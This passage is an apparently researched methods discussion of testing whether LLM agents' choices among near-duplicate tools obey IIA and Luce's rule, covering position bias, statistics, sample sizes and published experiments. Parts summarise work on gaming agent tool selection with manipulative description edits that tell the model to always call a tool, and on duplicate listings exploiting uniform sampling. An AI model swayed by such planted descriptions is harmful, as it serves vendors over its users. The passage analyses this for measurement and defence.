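Three tools have six possible orders, so an experimenter can run them all, but five tools have 120. Rotating the list requires fewer runs but leaves an imbalance. For example, two of the three orders ABC, BCA and CAB put A ahead of B. Li and colleagues evened this out by also rotating which tools carried the feature under study. Another remedy is to also run every rotation of the reversed list, which makes ten orders in total for five tools.

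The cleanest comparison puts the added tool last, so that A and B keep their positions. Putting it first moves both down, which mixes the effect of the new tool with the effect of the new positions. Rajput and colleagues ran all six orders but used those with the added tool last for their main comparison.

The experimenter should compute the log-odds separately for the orders with A ahead of B and those with B ahead of A, then average the two. Averaging the shares first gives the wrong log-odds. Suppose Luce's rule holds with weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, but being listed first multiplies a tool's weight by nine. The averaged shares on the base menu are then 0.537 and 0.463, which give log-odds of 0.15 instead of the 0.41 implied by the weights. Adding a copy of B and averaging the shares over all six orders moves the apparent log-odds by another 0.04, although no weight has changed.

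Averaging the log-odds removes a position effect only if being listed first adds the same amount for every tool. That amount can also differ greatly between menus. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found that list order strongly affected one model's choice between identical tools but had no effect when a coverage limit decided which tool could do the job. A position correction estimated on one menu therefore can't be applied to another.

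Every trial should start in a fresh session, as in Buchanan and Foster's experiment, so that earlier choices can't influence later ones. Repeats also need to be independent random draws. At temperature zero the model gives nearly the same answer each time, so 400 repeats may contain little more information than one.

The model can also drift during the experiment. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which examines how models choose between pairs of texts, reports first-choice rates of 11% and 49% in two runs of one comparison on the same day. An experimenter who ran the base menu in the morning and the larger menus in the afternoon could mistake a change like that for an effect of the added tool. Rajput and colleagues shuffled all their calls into one run, fixed the model version and repeated the base menu at the end.

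### How a first-position rule imitates IIA

Balancing the order of the tools removes the advantage that one tool would get from its place in the list. It can also hide that a model has no preference among the tools.

A model that always calls the first-listed tool passes the IIA test when tool order is random, even though its choices would be the same if the descriptions were blank. With two tools, A and B, each gets half the calls. When a copy of B is added, each of the three gets a third. The odds of A against B are 1 on both menus, so the pair shift is zero, and the pooled shift is −ln 2. Luce's rule with equal weights predicts exactly these values.

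The unrelated tool reveals this rule, because the currency converter also gets a third of the calls. The experimenter can also reverse the list and count how often the model picks the same tool. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* applies this check to text choices. Across 27 runs, order determined the choice for between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%.

Regression output can hide position bias. When a model in Li and colleagues' two-tool experiments always chose by position, the estimated effect of the feature under study was exactly zero. The data in that case contain no information about the model's preference, though a reader could mistake the zero for a precise finding of no preference. Experimenters need to check each model separately for position bias, because *BiasBusters* (2025) found strong position effects mainly in models with weak preferences among equivalent tools,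 and weak position effects mainly in models with strong preferences.

A partial position habit distorts the result less visibly. Suppose the model takes the first tool on half of all trials and chooses by content on the rest, with shares of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B and its copy together. The pair shift is then 0.36 nats, about half of ln 2. An experimenter who looked only at the averages would report partial substitution, although the model treats B and its copy as full substitutes whenever it chooses by content.

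### Separating shifts from noise

Chance alone shifts the measured log-odds between two menus. If the log-odds on each menu have a standard error of 0.2 nats, the measured shift will average 0.23 nats in absolute size even when the true shift is zero.

Averaging signed shifts over many requests removes this noise, but it also cancels real shifts in opposite directions. If an added tool moves the odds by +0.3 on half the requests and −0.3 on the other half, the mean shift is zero even though IIA fails on every request.

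Rajput and colleagues solve this by measuring each menu twice. Let ΔL be the shift in log-odds between the two menus, n₂ the difference between the two measurements of the two-option menu, and n₃ the same difference for the three-option menu. Their squared-excess statistic is

y = (ΔL)² − (n₂² + n₃²)/2.

To see why it works, write δ for the true shift and v₂ and v₃ for the noise variances of a single measurement on each menu. The expected value of (ΔL)² is δ² + v₂ + v₃. A repeat difference contains the noise of two measurements and no true shift, so n₂² has an expected value of 2v₂ and n₃² of 2v₃. Half their sum is v₂ + v₃, which leaves

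E[y] = δ².

This holds even if one menu is noisier than the other, provided that the errors are independent. The experimenter averages y over requests and takes the square root, which gives the typical size of the shift regardless of direction. On simulated data without any shift, Rajput and colleagues found that the statistic averaged zero, while subtracting the absolute noise from the absolute shift gave an upward bias. Negative values of y are common and have to stay in the average, because dropping them would reintroduce the upward bias.

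Their decision model returns probabilities, so every call yields a log-odds, whereas an agent's tool call yields only one choice. An experimenter can split each menu's trials into two blocks of, say, 200 and compute the log-odds in each. If ΔL uses the average of both blocks, its noise variance halves, and the term to subtract becomes (n₂² + n₃²)/4.

### Showing that the odds have not changed

Suppose 400 calls per menu give a pair shift of 0.05 nats with a standard error of 0.16. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.26 to 0.36. The shift is not significantly different from zero, but it is also compatible with half the shift that full substitution predicts, so the result does not show that IIA holds.

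To support IIA, the experimenter needs an equivalence test. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that the researcher first sets bounds within which an effect is too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out an effect above the upper bound and an effect below the lower one. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the bounds.

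Rajput and colleagues set bounds of ±0.10 nats for the pair shift. A shift of 0.10 would move a share from 50% to 52.5%, and is about a seventh of ln 2. Their criterion for Luce's rule also requires the 95% interval for the pooled shift to include −ln 2. This second requirement is weaker, because a noisy experiment produces a wide interval that can easily include that value. It also assumes that the model chooses the copy as often as the original.

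Researchers have to set equivalence bounds before collecting data, and no universal rule exists for choosing them. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests that researchers without a theoretical or practical threshold use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. Tool-choice experiments often have a practical threshold, such as the change in calls that would matter to a vendor or alter the agent's success rate.

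A shift can be both statistically significant and statistically equivalent to zero, as Lakens points out. With 40,000 calls per menu, an experimenter might measure a shift of 0.05 nats with a standard error of 0.016. IIA is then false in the strict sense but accurate enough for anyone who accepts equivalence bounds of ±0.10 nats.

### How many calls are enough

With independent trials, the variance of a log-odds is approximately the sum of the reciprocals of the two counts. With 400 calls on the base menu, the model picks A about 240 times and B 160 times. If it treats a copy of B as a full substitute, 400 calls on the larger menu give A 240, B 80 and the copy 80. The standard error of the pair shift is therefore

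√(1/240 + 1/160 + 1/240 + 1/80) = 0.165.

The expected shift of 0.69 nats is 4.2 standard errors, so 400 calls per menu are ample to distinguish full substitution from Luce's rule. Testing a base menu and five additions takes 2,400 calls per request.

Small shifts take far more calls to detect. When choices are close to Luce's rule, the larger menu has shares of 0.43, 0.29 and 0.29, and the variance of the pair shift with N calls per menu is about 10/N. Detecting a shift of 0.10 nats with 80% power at the 5% level requires a standard error of 0.10/2.8, which takes about 7,850 calls per menu. Showing equivalence within ±0.10 nats takes about 8,600 by Lakens's approximation, if the true shift is zero. With 400 calls per menu, the 90% interval extends 0.26 nats on either side of the estimate, so no result could establish equivalence within ±0.10.

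According to Seshadri and Ugander, Luce estimated in his 1959 book that comparing the odds on a two-option and a three-option menu would need thousands of observations. That many were hard to collect in experiments on people but are practical to collect with language models.

Position effects increase the number of trials needed. In the earlier example, where first place multiplies a tool's weight by nine, the shares within each order are so uneven that the variance of the base menu's log-odds nearly triples.

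The experimenter can spread 8,000 calls per menu over 20 requests, but the result then describes the average of those 20. Generalising to other requests adds a second source of error. If the true shift varies between requests with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, using 20 requests contributes a standard error of 0.067, about twice the 0.035 from sampling the calls. Detecting an average shift of 0.10 nats would then take about 90 requests with 400 calls each per menu, or 36,000 calls. About 230 requests with 50 calls each would detect the same shift with 11,500 calls. It is therefore usually better to use more requests with fewer calls each, as long as each request has enough calls for both tools to appear. Confidence intervals should treat the request as the unit, as Rajput and colleagues did by resampling whole items.

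Regularity concerns a share rather than odds, so testing it needs a separate sample-size calculation. With 80% power, detecting a rise in B's share from 40% to 50% takes about 400 calls per menu, and detecting a rise from 40% to 43% takes about 4,200.

### The Hausman–McFadden test

Economists often have data from only one menu, such as a survey of how people travel to work. McFadden and Hausman (1984), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, devised a test for that situation. The analyst fits a logit to all the choices, then deletes one option along with every trial in which somebody chose it, and fits the logit again. If IIA holds, both fits estimate the same coefficients. For a single coefficient, the statistic is

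H = (b_r − b_f)² / (v_r − v_f),

where b_f and v_f are the estimate and its variance from the full data, and b_r and v_r are those from the reduced data. A large H counts against IIA.

The test has performed poorly in simulations. With four options, Fok and Paap (2019) found in *New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models* that a version meant to reject a correct logit 5% of the time rejected it in 15% of samples of 400 or 1,000 choices and in 8% of samples of 10,000. When a nested logit had generated the data, the test rejected the standard logit in only 10% of samples of 400, after correction for false rejections. Their own test, which compares all pairs of options, rejected it in 64%.

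H can be negative, although its theoretical distribution allows only positive values. Vijverberg (2011), in *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test*, found that 16.2% of the results reported in the literature were negative, and most of the studies that reported them took them as support for IIA. Vijverberg attributes the negative values to the usual estimate of v_r, which treats the set of remaining trials as fixed, although chance determines which trials remain. A corrected version exists, but researchers rarely use it. Cheng and Long (2007), in *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, concluded that tests based on deleting options are unsatisfactory for applied work.

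A more basic limitation for tool choice is that the test deletes rows of data but never shows the model a shorter list of tools. Suppose the model gets the same request 1,000 times with a fixed menu of A, B and C, and a logit that gives each tool its own constant is fitted to its choices. Deleting the trials in which the model chose C doesn't change the counts of A and B, so the fits before and after the deletion agree perfectly, whatever the model would do if C disappeared from its prompt. The test can show that a logit fits a usage log badly only if features of the tools or requests vary between trials. Changing the menu, where possible, is a much more direct test.

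McFadden and Hausman also proposed fitting a nested logit and testing whether its parameter (m above) equals 1. This test suits an experiment with copies because the experimenter knows in advance which tools belong in the same nest.

### When one tool always wins

When one tool wins every trial, the log-odds have no finite value, a problem called separation. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* describes the general case, in which a variable or combination of variables perfectly separates the two outcomes. The fitting routine then pushes the coefficient towards infinity and stops at an arbitrary point, so different programs give different estimates.

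Firth's correction, a small penalty on extreme coefficients, always gives finite estimates, according to *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence*. In the simplest case, it amounts to adding half a call to each tool's count. But a tool chosen in every trial then gets log-odds of 6.7 after 400 trials and 5.3 after 100, so a shift computed from these estimates partly reflects the size of the experiment.

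A bound is more informative. If B receives none of 400 calls, its true share is below 0.75% with 95% confidence, so the log-odds of A against B are at least 4.9. This bound can be enough to show a shift. If B received 160 of 400 calls before a tool was added and none afterwards, the odds have clearly changed, even though the exact size of the change is unknown.

*Bring More Data!* compares Firth's correction with collecting observations until separation disappears, and finds the second approach adequate but inefficient. With tools, more data may never remove separation, since some models choose the same tool every time. Spending the calls on a different request is usually better. Regularity can still be tested under separation because the test needs only shares. For example, B's share might rise from 0 in 400 calls to 30 in 400 after a decoy is added.

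### Trials with no call or several calls

Some trials end without a tool call because the model answers in text or asks the user a question. If adding a tool changes how often this happens, excluding these trials can create a false violation of regularity.

Suppose that a model calls tools A and B in 200 trials each out of 400. After a third tool is added, which the model never calls, it calls A in 200 trials, B in 120, and no tool in 80. A's share rises from 50% to 62.5% of trials with a call but stays at 50% of all trials, so regularity holds. The experimenter should therefore treat "no call" as an option on every menu and divide by all valid trials. With either denominator, the log-odds of A against B rise by 0.51 nats, which is a real violation of IIA.

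Several calls in one response complicate the analysis because the tools' shares can add up to more than one. A model that sends the same email through both B and its copy has not chosen between them. Turning off parallel calls, as Li and colleagues did, restores a single choice but also changes the agent under test. If the experimenter leaves them on, they must count each combination of tools as a separate option, since regularity and IIA do not constrain raw call rates. In a task with several steps, only the tool chosen before any result comes back is comparable across menus, because a later call may be a response to an error message.

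### From result to conclusion

The table applies to experiments with balanced orders, fresh sessions, analysis by request, and either a temperature of 1 or tool names whose first tokens differ.

| Observed result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Every tool, including the unrelated one, gets an equal share, and the model always picks the first | The model follows list order, and the data show nothing about preferences |
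| Pair shift not significant, but its 90% interval extends beyond ±0.10 | None without more calls |
| 90% interval for the pair shift within ±0.10, and choices agree when the list is reversed | IIA holds on average within that tolerance for the tested addition |
| Mean shift near zero, but mean squared excess clearly positive | IIA fails on individual requests, in different directions |
| Copy of B added: pair shift near ln 2, pooled shift near zero | The copies are full substitutes; Luce's rule fails, but random utility can stand |
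| Copy of B added: pair shift clearly between zero and ln 2 | Luce's rule fails; partial substitution is one explanation, a partial position habit another |
| Unrelated tool shifts the odds as much as the copy does | Luce's rule fails, but resemblance is not shown to be the cause |
| Dominated version of B added: odds move towards B, but no existing share rises | Luce's rule fails; random utility can stand |
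| B's share of all valid trials rises after an addition | Regularity fails, and with it every random-utility model with menu-independent utilities |
| One tool wins every trial on both menus | Only a bound on the odds; the size of any shift is unknown |

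## Experiments on near-duplicate tools

A direct test of IIA would measure how often an agent picks each of two tools, then add a copy of one and measure again. Li and colleagues ran similar experiments in August and September 2026, though their aim was to learn which parts of a tool's entry make a model choose it. They offered models several tools that did the same job and differed in a single field. Some menus had one tool with a given wording and others had two or three, so the results also show whether a wording's advantage depends on how many tools have it.

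### One field at a time

The experiment covered five tasks, with 50 requests each: sending an email, getting the weather, opening an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub, placing an order, and creating a pull request (a proposal to change code). The models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. Li and colleagues left the sampling settings at their defaults, turned off the models' reasoning where they could, and set it to the minimum for Gemini.

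Each task had two versions of the server name, the tool name, the description and the parameter schema. For names and schemas, one version was common in public catalogues (for example, `email-server`) and the other was less common (`message-server`). The plain description for email was "Send a new email." and the fuller one also explained the parameters and the return value.

Two-tool menus had one tool with each version. Three-tool menus had one or two tools with the common or fuller version, and five-tool menus had two or three. For each model, task and field, this gave 100 trials with two tools, 300 with three and 1,000 with five.

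Each result is a coefficient in nats that measures the advantage of the common or fuller version, adjusted for list position. On three-tool menus, schemas had the largest effect, with a median coefficient size of 3.82 nats (a 46-fold change in the odds), compared with 1.48 nats for server names. Of the 30 description coefficients, 21 had 95% intervals that excluded zero, and all 21 favoured the fuller description. Tool names rarely mattered, with only 6 of 29 intervals excluding zero.

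Some of these tools were not near-duplicates, though. In the GitHub task, models chose between tools with separate fields for the owner, repository, title and text, and a tool that took a single dictionary without listing what should go in it. They chose the tools with separate fields in at least 93% of trials, which is sensible because they would have had to guess the dictionary's contents.

Short parameter descriptions can also make a rarely chosen tool a near-duplicate of its rival. Without field descriptions, the five models chose an email tool with a `to` parameter over one with `recipient_id` in 90% to 99% of trials. When both parameters had the same description, they chose the `to` tool in only 50% to 60%. The name `recipient_id` could even lead models to pass over the only suitable tool. When a request asked for a copy to a third person and only the `recipient_id` tool could send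 one, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials.

Preferences also varied with the wording of the request, so any weight a tool has depends on the request as well as the tool. When a request named a repository's owner and the repository separately, Qwen preferred separate fields for them by 6.05 nats. When the request joined them into one path, Qwen preferred a single field by 1.01 nats. The other four models still preferred separate fields, but less strongly.

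### How often the first-listed tool wins

When two tools for placing orders differed only in their server or tool names, all five models picked the first-listed one in 92% to 100% of trials. With three GitHub tools that differed only in tool name, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen picked the first in 79% to 96% of trials, compared with 33% by chance. A strong preference could override this tendency. GPT picked the order tool with separate fields in 97% of trials and the first-listed tool in 51%. Qwen picked the first-listed order tool whichever field differed.

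Other experiments measured the effect of listing order when tools had identical descriptions. In a preregistered study, *Advertising to Agents* found that GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano each picked the first-listed tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second (roughly 86% against 14%). In an earlier, exploratory experiment by the same author, GPT-5.4 mini picked the first tool in 97% of trials, o4-mini in 86%, and DeepSeek-V3 in 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it in only 21%, strongly favouring the second.

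Li and colleagues found that the same Claude model always chose the first of two order tools when they differed in name or description. The two experiments used different tasks, tool names and settings, including whether the model had to call a tool. The same model can therefore favor tools listed earlier in one experiment and tools listed later in another.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B two tools with the same description and parameters, and let the models call both. GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of test cases and the second in 13.6%, while Qwen2.5-7B used the first in 76.7% and never used the second. GPT-4.1 used at least one of the tools correctly in 81.0% of cases, so it used both correctly in 12.8% and only the second in 0.8%. Most of its correct calls to the second tool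 were made in addition to calls to the first and did not replace them.

### When a wording is rare and when it is common

Under IIA, the odds of choosing a tool with a fuller description over one with a plain description should be the same whether one, two or three of the available tools have the fuller one. In an appendix, Li and colleagues fitted their email results separately for each mix of versions, though they did not present this as a test of IIA. The comparisons and conversions that follow are new calculations from their published figures.

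Full substitution also makes a definite prediction. Suppose that all the tools with the fuller description together get a share p, however many there are. If one of three tools has it, that tool gets p and each plain tool gets (1 − p)/2. If two of three have it, each gets p/2 and the plain tool gets 1 − p. The log-odds of a fuller tool against a plain one are therefore

ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln 2 in the first case, and

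ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln 2 in the second.

The coefficient should fall by 2 ln 2, or 1.39 nats. On five-tool menus, going from two fuller tools to three should lower it by 2 ln(3/2), or 0.81 nats. Under IIA, it should not change in either case.

The table shows the coefficients for the email task. An asterisk marks those whose 95% interval includes zero.

| Field and model | One of three tools | Two of three | Two of five | Three of five |
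|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description, Gemini | 3.50 | −1.83 | 2.12 | −0.55 |
| Description, GPT | 2.17 | 0.35* | 1.15 | 0.06* |
| Description, DeepSeek | 3.86 | 0.00* | 1.43 | −0.37* |
| Server name, GPT | 1.99 | 3.02 | 1.41 | 2.45 |
| Server name, Claude | 0.00* | 2.88 | 0.45* | 2.08 |
| Server name, DeepSeek | 0.01* | 0.00* | −0.78 | 1.01 |
| Schema, GPT | 4.04 | 4.50 | 5.02 | 5.60 |
| Schema, Claude | 4.71 | 4.39 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
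| Schema, DeepSeek | 3.85 | 1.90 | 4.05 | 3.26 |

The fuller description helped a tool when few tools on the menu had it, but stopped helping or did harm when most did. Gemini's coefficient fell by 5.33 nats on three-tool menus and by 2.67 nats on five-tool menus, far more than full substitution predicts. It went from positive to negative both times, and all four of its intervals exclude zero. No fixed advantage for the fuller description can fit these results, so Luce's rule fails for Gemini here. GPT's coefficient fell by 1.82 and 1.09 nats, which is closer to what full substitution predicts.

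By contrast, the common server name gained an advantage when more tools shared it, which is the direction of an attraction effect. Claude's coefficient rose the most, from 0.00 to 2.88, but this is weak evidence because the zero may only mean that Claude chose by position when one tool had the common name. DeepSeek's results on five-tool menus are better evidence because its coefficient rose from −0.78 to 1.01 and both intervals exclude zero.

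GPT's and Claude's schema coefficients changed by less than 0.6 nats, much closer to the zero change that IIA requires. This doesn't show that IIA holds, because the estimates can depend on very few choices. A coefficient of 4.04 implies that two tools with the less common schema together get only about 3% of choices, or five trials in 150, so a couple of choices either way would shift the estimate considerably. DeepSeek's coefficient fell by 1.95 nats on three-tool menus, so even the schema effect was not stable for every model.

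### Gemini's implied shares

Coefficients convert into shares if one sets list position aside. On a menu with h fuller tools and l plain ones, a coefficient b gives each plain tool a share of

1 / (h × exp(b) + l).

The two-tool coefficient for Gemini's email descriptions was 1.59. With the two three-tool coefficients, this gives:

| Menu | Coefficient | Each fuller tool | Each plain tool |
|---|---|---|---|
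| One fuller, one plain | 1.59 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| One fuller, two plain | 3.50 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Two fuller, one plain | −1.83 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

The bottom row adds a copy of the fuller tool to the tools in the top row. Between the two rows, the pair shift for the plain tool is 3.42 nats and the pooled shift is 2.73 nats. Full substitution would give a pair shift of 0.69 nats and a pooled shift of zero.

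Adding a second fuller tool raises the plain tool's share from 0.17 to 0.76. At face value, this breaks regularity, which every random-utility model implies. Adding a second plain tool instead raises the fuller tool's share from 0.83 to 0.94. In both cases, Gemini seems to favour the tool that stands out from the other two.

The evidence against regularity is weaker than the evidence against IIA. The published intervals exclude zero, but this shows only that the plain tool's share was below a half on the two-tool menu and above a third on the three-tool menu, which are the shares Luce's rule gives with equal weights. If there were no position effects, the numbers of trials would give 95% intervals of about 0.11 to 0.26 for the two-tool share and 0.68 to 0.82 for the three-tool share, which are far apart. Position effects would widen these intervals.

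They would also change the shares. If being listed first multiplied a tool's weight by nine, the plain tool's share, averaged over orders, would rise from 0.33 to 0.58. If it multiplied the weight by a hundred, the share would fall from 0.48 to 0.37, and regularity would hold. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, which used two email tools that differed in all four fields, being listed first multiplied a tool's weight by 2 to 12 for the four models with precise estimates, including Gemini. Order usually mattered more when tools differed in only one field, so a larger factor is possible.

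### Observed choices in the GitHub task

For the GitHub task, Li and colleagues also published the observed percentages, which don't depend on a fitted model. Gemini chose a tool with the fuller description in 93.3% of trials when one of three tools had it, and in 84.0% when two did. Qwen did so in 92.7% and 92.0%.

Luce's rule predicts that the preferred description's total would rise to about 98% for both models, because a second tool with that description should add to it. Qwen's total barely changed, as expected under full substitution, and Gemini's fell. The log-odds advantage of a tool with a fuller description over one with a plain description dropped by 2.37 nats for Gemini and 1.48 for Qwen, compared with 1.39 under full substitution. Both models therefore show a similarity effect. Gemini's effect is much milder than in the email task, where the drop was 5.33 nats, and here Gemini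 still preferred the fuller description in both cases.

Regularity limits these percentages too. If the fuller tool's share is q on a menu with one plain rival, adding a second plain tool cannot raise that share above q, and adding a second fuller tool instead cannot raise the plain tool's share above 1 − q. So if copies are interchangeable and the orders are balanced, the only fuller tool's share on the first three-tool menu and the only plain tool's share on the second can total at most 1.

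For Qwen they add up to 0.927 + 0.080 = 1.007, almost exactly the limit, and for Gemini to 0.933 + 0.160 = 1.093. Gemini's excess is about 2.6 standard errors if every trial is independent, but the trials reused the same 50 requests, so the real uncertainty may be larger. This is also one result picked from several. In the email task, Gemini's implied shares add up to 1.70. The GitHub figures support the direction of that result but not its size.

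The server-name percentages again go in the opposite direction. GPT chose the common server name in 95.3% of trials when one of three GitHub tools had it and in 99.3% when two did. Gemini usually avoided that name, choosing it in 3.3% and 21.3% of trials respectively. The log-odds of choosing a tool with the common name rose by 0.60 nats for GPT and 0.68 for Gemini. With 150 trials per menu, neither rise is distinguishable from zero, so IIA could hold. Gemini's result is, however, about four standard errors from full substitution.

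Shared name beginnings could explain the difference, since each tool's full name starts with its server name. If a provider's default settings favour the likeliest tokens, as a temperature below 1 does, tools whose names begin alike gain as a group. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it can't account for the description results, because all the names in those comparisons began the same way.

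The fuller email description might also affect how models read the other entries. In the description comparisons, every email tool used the unpopular `recipient_id` parameter, and the fuller description explained that the parameter takes an email address. After reading this, a model may be more willing to use a plain tool with the same parameter. That would violate IIA for a sensible reason, though it doesn't explain why Gemini would then prefer the plain tool.

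### How far these results reach

Li and colleagues published results by mix of versions for only two tasks, giving coefficients for one and percentages for the other. They estimated position effects separately for each mix, so a coefficient may change partly because the position estimates differ. The percentages and coefficients also pool 50 requests, which can make choices that follow Luce's rule look like substitution. Pooling could explain Qwen's result, but not a true violation of regularity.

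The models also chose with little or no reasoning, so the experiment does not show how an agent would choose if it compared the entries in writing before calling a tool. Such an agent might notice that two entries describe the same service, or might settle on one for reasons unrelated to the others.

*Advertising to Agents* allows a rough check on another set of menus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a tool with a promotional description over one plain rival in 63% to 68% of trials, depending on which tasks are counted. If the promoted tool had four plain rivals, each as attractive as that one, Luce's rule would predict 30% to 34%. Claude chose it in 47% of trials on a five-tool menu, which suggests that the plain tools partly substituted for one another. But the rivals on the larger menu may have been less attractive than the single rival, and Claude's strong habit of choosing by menu order distorts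 both figures.

### Edited descriptions on two-tool menus

Faghih and colleagues measured much larger effects of wording, but on menus of at most two tools. They took test cases from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of how accurately models call functions. Each request in these cases came with a single suitable tool. They added a second tool with the same parameters and an edited description, and ran every case with the tools in both orders.

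Adding one sentence that described the tool as the most effective for its purpose and told the model to call it whenever possible raised the edited tool's usage to over seven times the original's. With several edits combined, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 75.6% of cases and the original in 6.2%, a ratio of 12 to 1. The ratio for Qwen2.5-7B was 11 to 1.

A ratio from one menu can't test IIA, because Luce's rule fits any two positive shares. If the edited tool competed with nine copies of the original, Luce's rule would predict from GPT-4.1's ratio that the edited tool would get 58% of calls. If the nine copies were full substitutes for one another, it would get 92%. The experiment fits both predictions equally well. The edit might also become less effective if several tools adopted it, since Gemini's preference for a fuller email description reversed when two of three tools had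 one.

Faghih and colleagues also compared the edits in pairs on ten models, which allows an indirect check of fixed weights. Under Luce's rule, odds multiply, so if X beats Y by 3 to 1 and Y beats Z by 2 to 1, X must beat Z by 6 to 1. The choices of OpenAI's o4-mini seem to violate this rule badly. The tool with the assertive sentence beat the original by 87.2% to 0.0%, but beat the tool with the combined edits by only 48.3% to 37.2%. The tool with the combined edits should therefore have beaten the original almost every time, but it won by only 45.4% to 37.8%.

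These rates average over the two list orders, though. A model that gives each tool a fixed weight would produce similar rates if it took the first-listed tool unless another description was overwhelmingly stronger. Suppose the assertive tool is far stronger than the combined one, and the combined one far stronger than the original, but neither gap is large enough to overcome list order. Both comparisons would then come out nearly even, while the larger gap between the assertive tool and the original would lead the model to choose the assertive tool every time. Separate results for each order would show whether this happened.

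### Five equivalent tools at a time

*BiasBusters*, by Blankenstein and colleagues, used larger menus of real services. The researchers collected ten groups of five tools from the online marketplace RapidAPI. All the tools in a group did the same job, such as forecasting the weather or identifying a language, and each group had 100 requests that any of its tools could answer. The researchers ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had each write a short chain of reasoning before choosing.

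Their measure of bias is the distance between a model's choice shares and an even split. For K tools with shares P₁ to P_K, it is

δ = ½ × (|P₁ − 1/K| + … + |P_K − 1/K|).

This measure is the fraction of calls that would have to move to another tool to make the shares equal. With five tools, it can range from 0 to 0.8. Its average over the ten groups ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

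The researchers applied the same formula to list positions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had the strongest position bias, at 0.50, and Qwen3 235B the weakest, at 0.17. If only the first position received more than an equal share of 20%, DeepSeek would have picked the first-listed tool in about 70% of trials and Qwen3 in about 37%.

The main experiment always showed the same five tools together, so it cannot test IIA either. Other experiments in the study changed the menu, including one in which the researchers swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in a group. In one group, the shares of the three untouched tools changed too. Luce's rule allows those shares to change only by the same factor, so comparing their ratios before and after the swap could have tested IIA. The study shows the shares in a chart but does not compare the ratios.

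In another experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3 235B menus of two, three and four sentiment-analysis tools from one group. They reported δ as a percentage of its maximum for each menu size, and found that it depended heavily on which tools they included. Tools with fixed weights can produce the same dependence. If A has a weight of 0.50, B 0.30 and C 0.20, δ is 25% of its maximum for all three tools, 25% for A and B, 20% for B and C, and 43% for A and C. The study does not report each tool's share of the choices for these menus, which would have made it possible to test whether the weights were fixed.

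### Why uniform sampling rewards duplicate listings

*BiasBusters* also proposes a remedy. A small model reads the request and returns the subset of tools that can do the job, and a program then picks one of them uniformly at random. In tests with GPT-4.1 mini, the remedy cut the bias between tools from 0.34 to 0.11 and the position bias from 0.42 to 0.08. Of the tools the small model returned, 99.6% could do the job.

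Uniform sampling removes the advantage of an attractive description, but it creates an advantage for listing a service twice. Suppose that five providers offer the same service and each has one listing. Each gets a fifth of the calls. If one of them adds a copy, six listings get a sixth each, so that provider receives a third of the calls, twice as much as any rival. In general, a provider with k listings against n − 1 rivals with one each receives

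k / (n − 1 + k).

With five listings against four rivals, the provider would get 56% of the calls.

This is Luce's rule with equal weights, so the provider's gain violates neither IIA nor regularity. If the original model treated the copies as full substitutes, a second listing would not have increased the provider's share before the remedy, but would double it relative to each rival's afterwards.

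Filter errors would add to the advantage of having two listings. In the researchers' tests, the filter missed about 11% of suitable tools. If it missed each listing independently, a provider with one listing would drop out of about 11% of draws, and a provider with two would drop out of about 1.3%.

*Advertising to Agents* recommends that registries hide promotional text from agents and randomise the order of tools. In its mathematical model, each of N providers receives a share of 1/N under this policy, but every provider has only one listing. With duplicate listings, the policy has the same flaw as uniform sampling.

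A host could avoid this by drawing a provider at random first and then one of that provider's suitable listings. A second listing would then split the provider's share rather than increase it. But the host would have to know which listings come from the same provider, and a provider that registered the copy under another company's name would still get two chances in the draw.

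## Clone tests on models that route requests

In October and November 2026, two teams tested what happens when a menu gains a paraphrase of an existing option, using models that return a probability for every option. They found shifts in opposite directions. Their options were labels for the intent or topic of a text, such as "card terms inquiry", rather than tools, and each text had one right label. The results therefore apply to tool choice only by analogy, but unlike the tool experiments, these were planned tests of added options.

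### How decision models score options

A decision model reads a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing an answer. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) lists three uses: routing a support ticket, checking a request against a policy and picking the right tool for an agent. The best-known model is Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in early access on 15 September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026).

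*Jev in the Wild* (2026) describes a program that asks Jev which tier of language model should handle each request, then applies its own confidence rules to the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives code for a similar tool router, which calls the top tool if Jev's confidence is at least 0.65 and otherwise asks a larger language model to choose. With such a threshold, an added option can change what the agent does even if the top choice stays the same. For example, a shift of 0.3 nats can lower a probability from 0.70 to 0.63, which would trigger the fallback.

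A decision model can score its options separately or together. If it scores them separately, each option's score depends only on the text and that option, so the probabilities follow Luce's rule exactly.

If the model encodes the options together in one text sequence, its attention layers let each option's representation draw on the others, so a new option can change the scores of the old ones. Roitman attributes violations of IIA to the final softmax, but the softmax is the same whether the model encodes the options together or separately.

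### Five kinds of added option

Rajput and colleagues tested version 1.13.0 of Jev with 299,463 calls, which cost about $7. They registered their hypotheses and froze all the materials before the first measurement. Their two main datasets were banking questions with 77 intents and assistant requests with 150 intents. They used news articles with four topics as a control.

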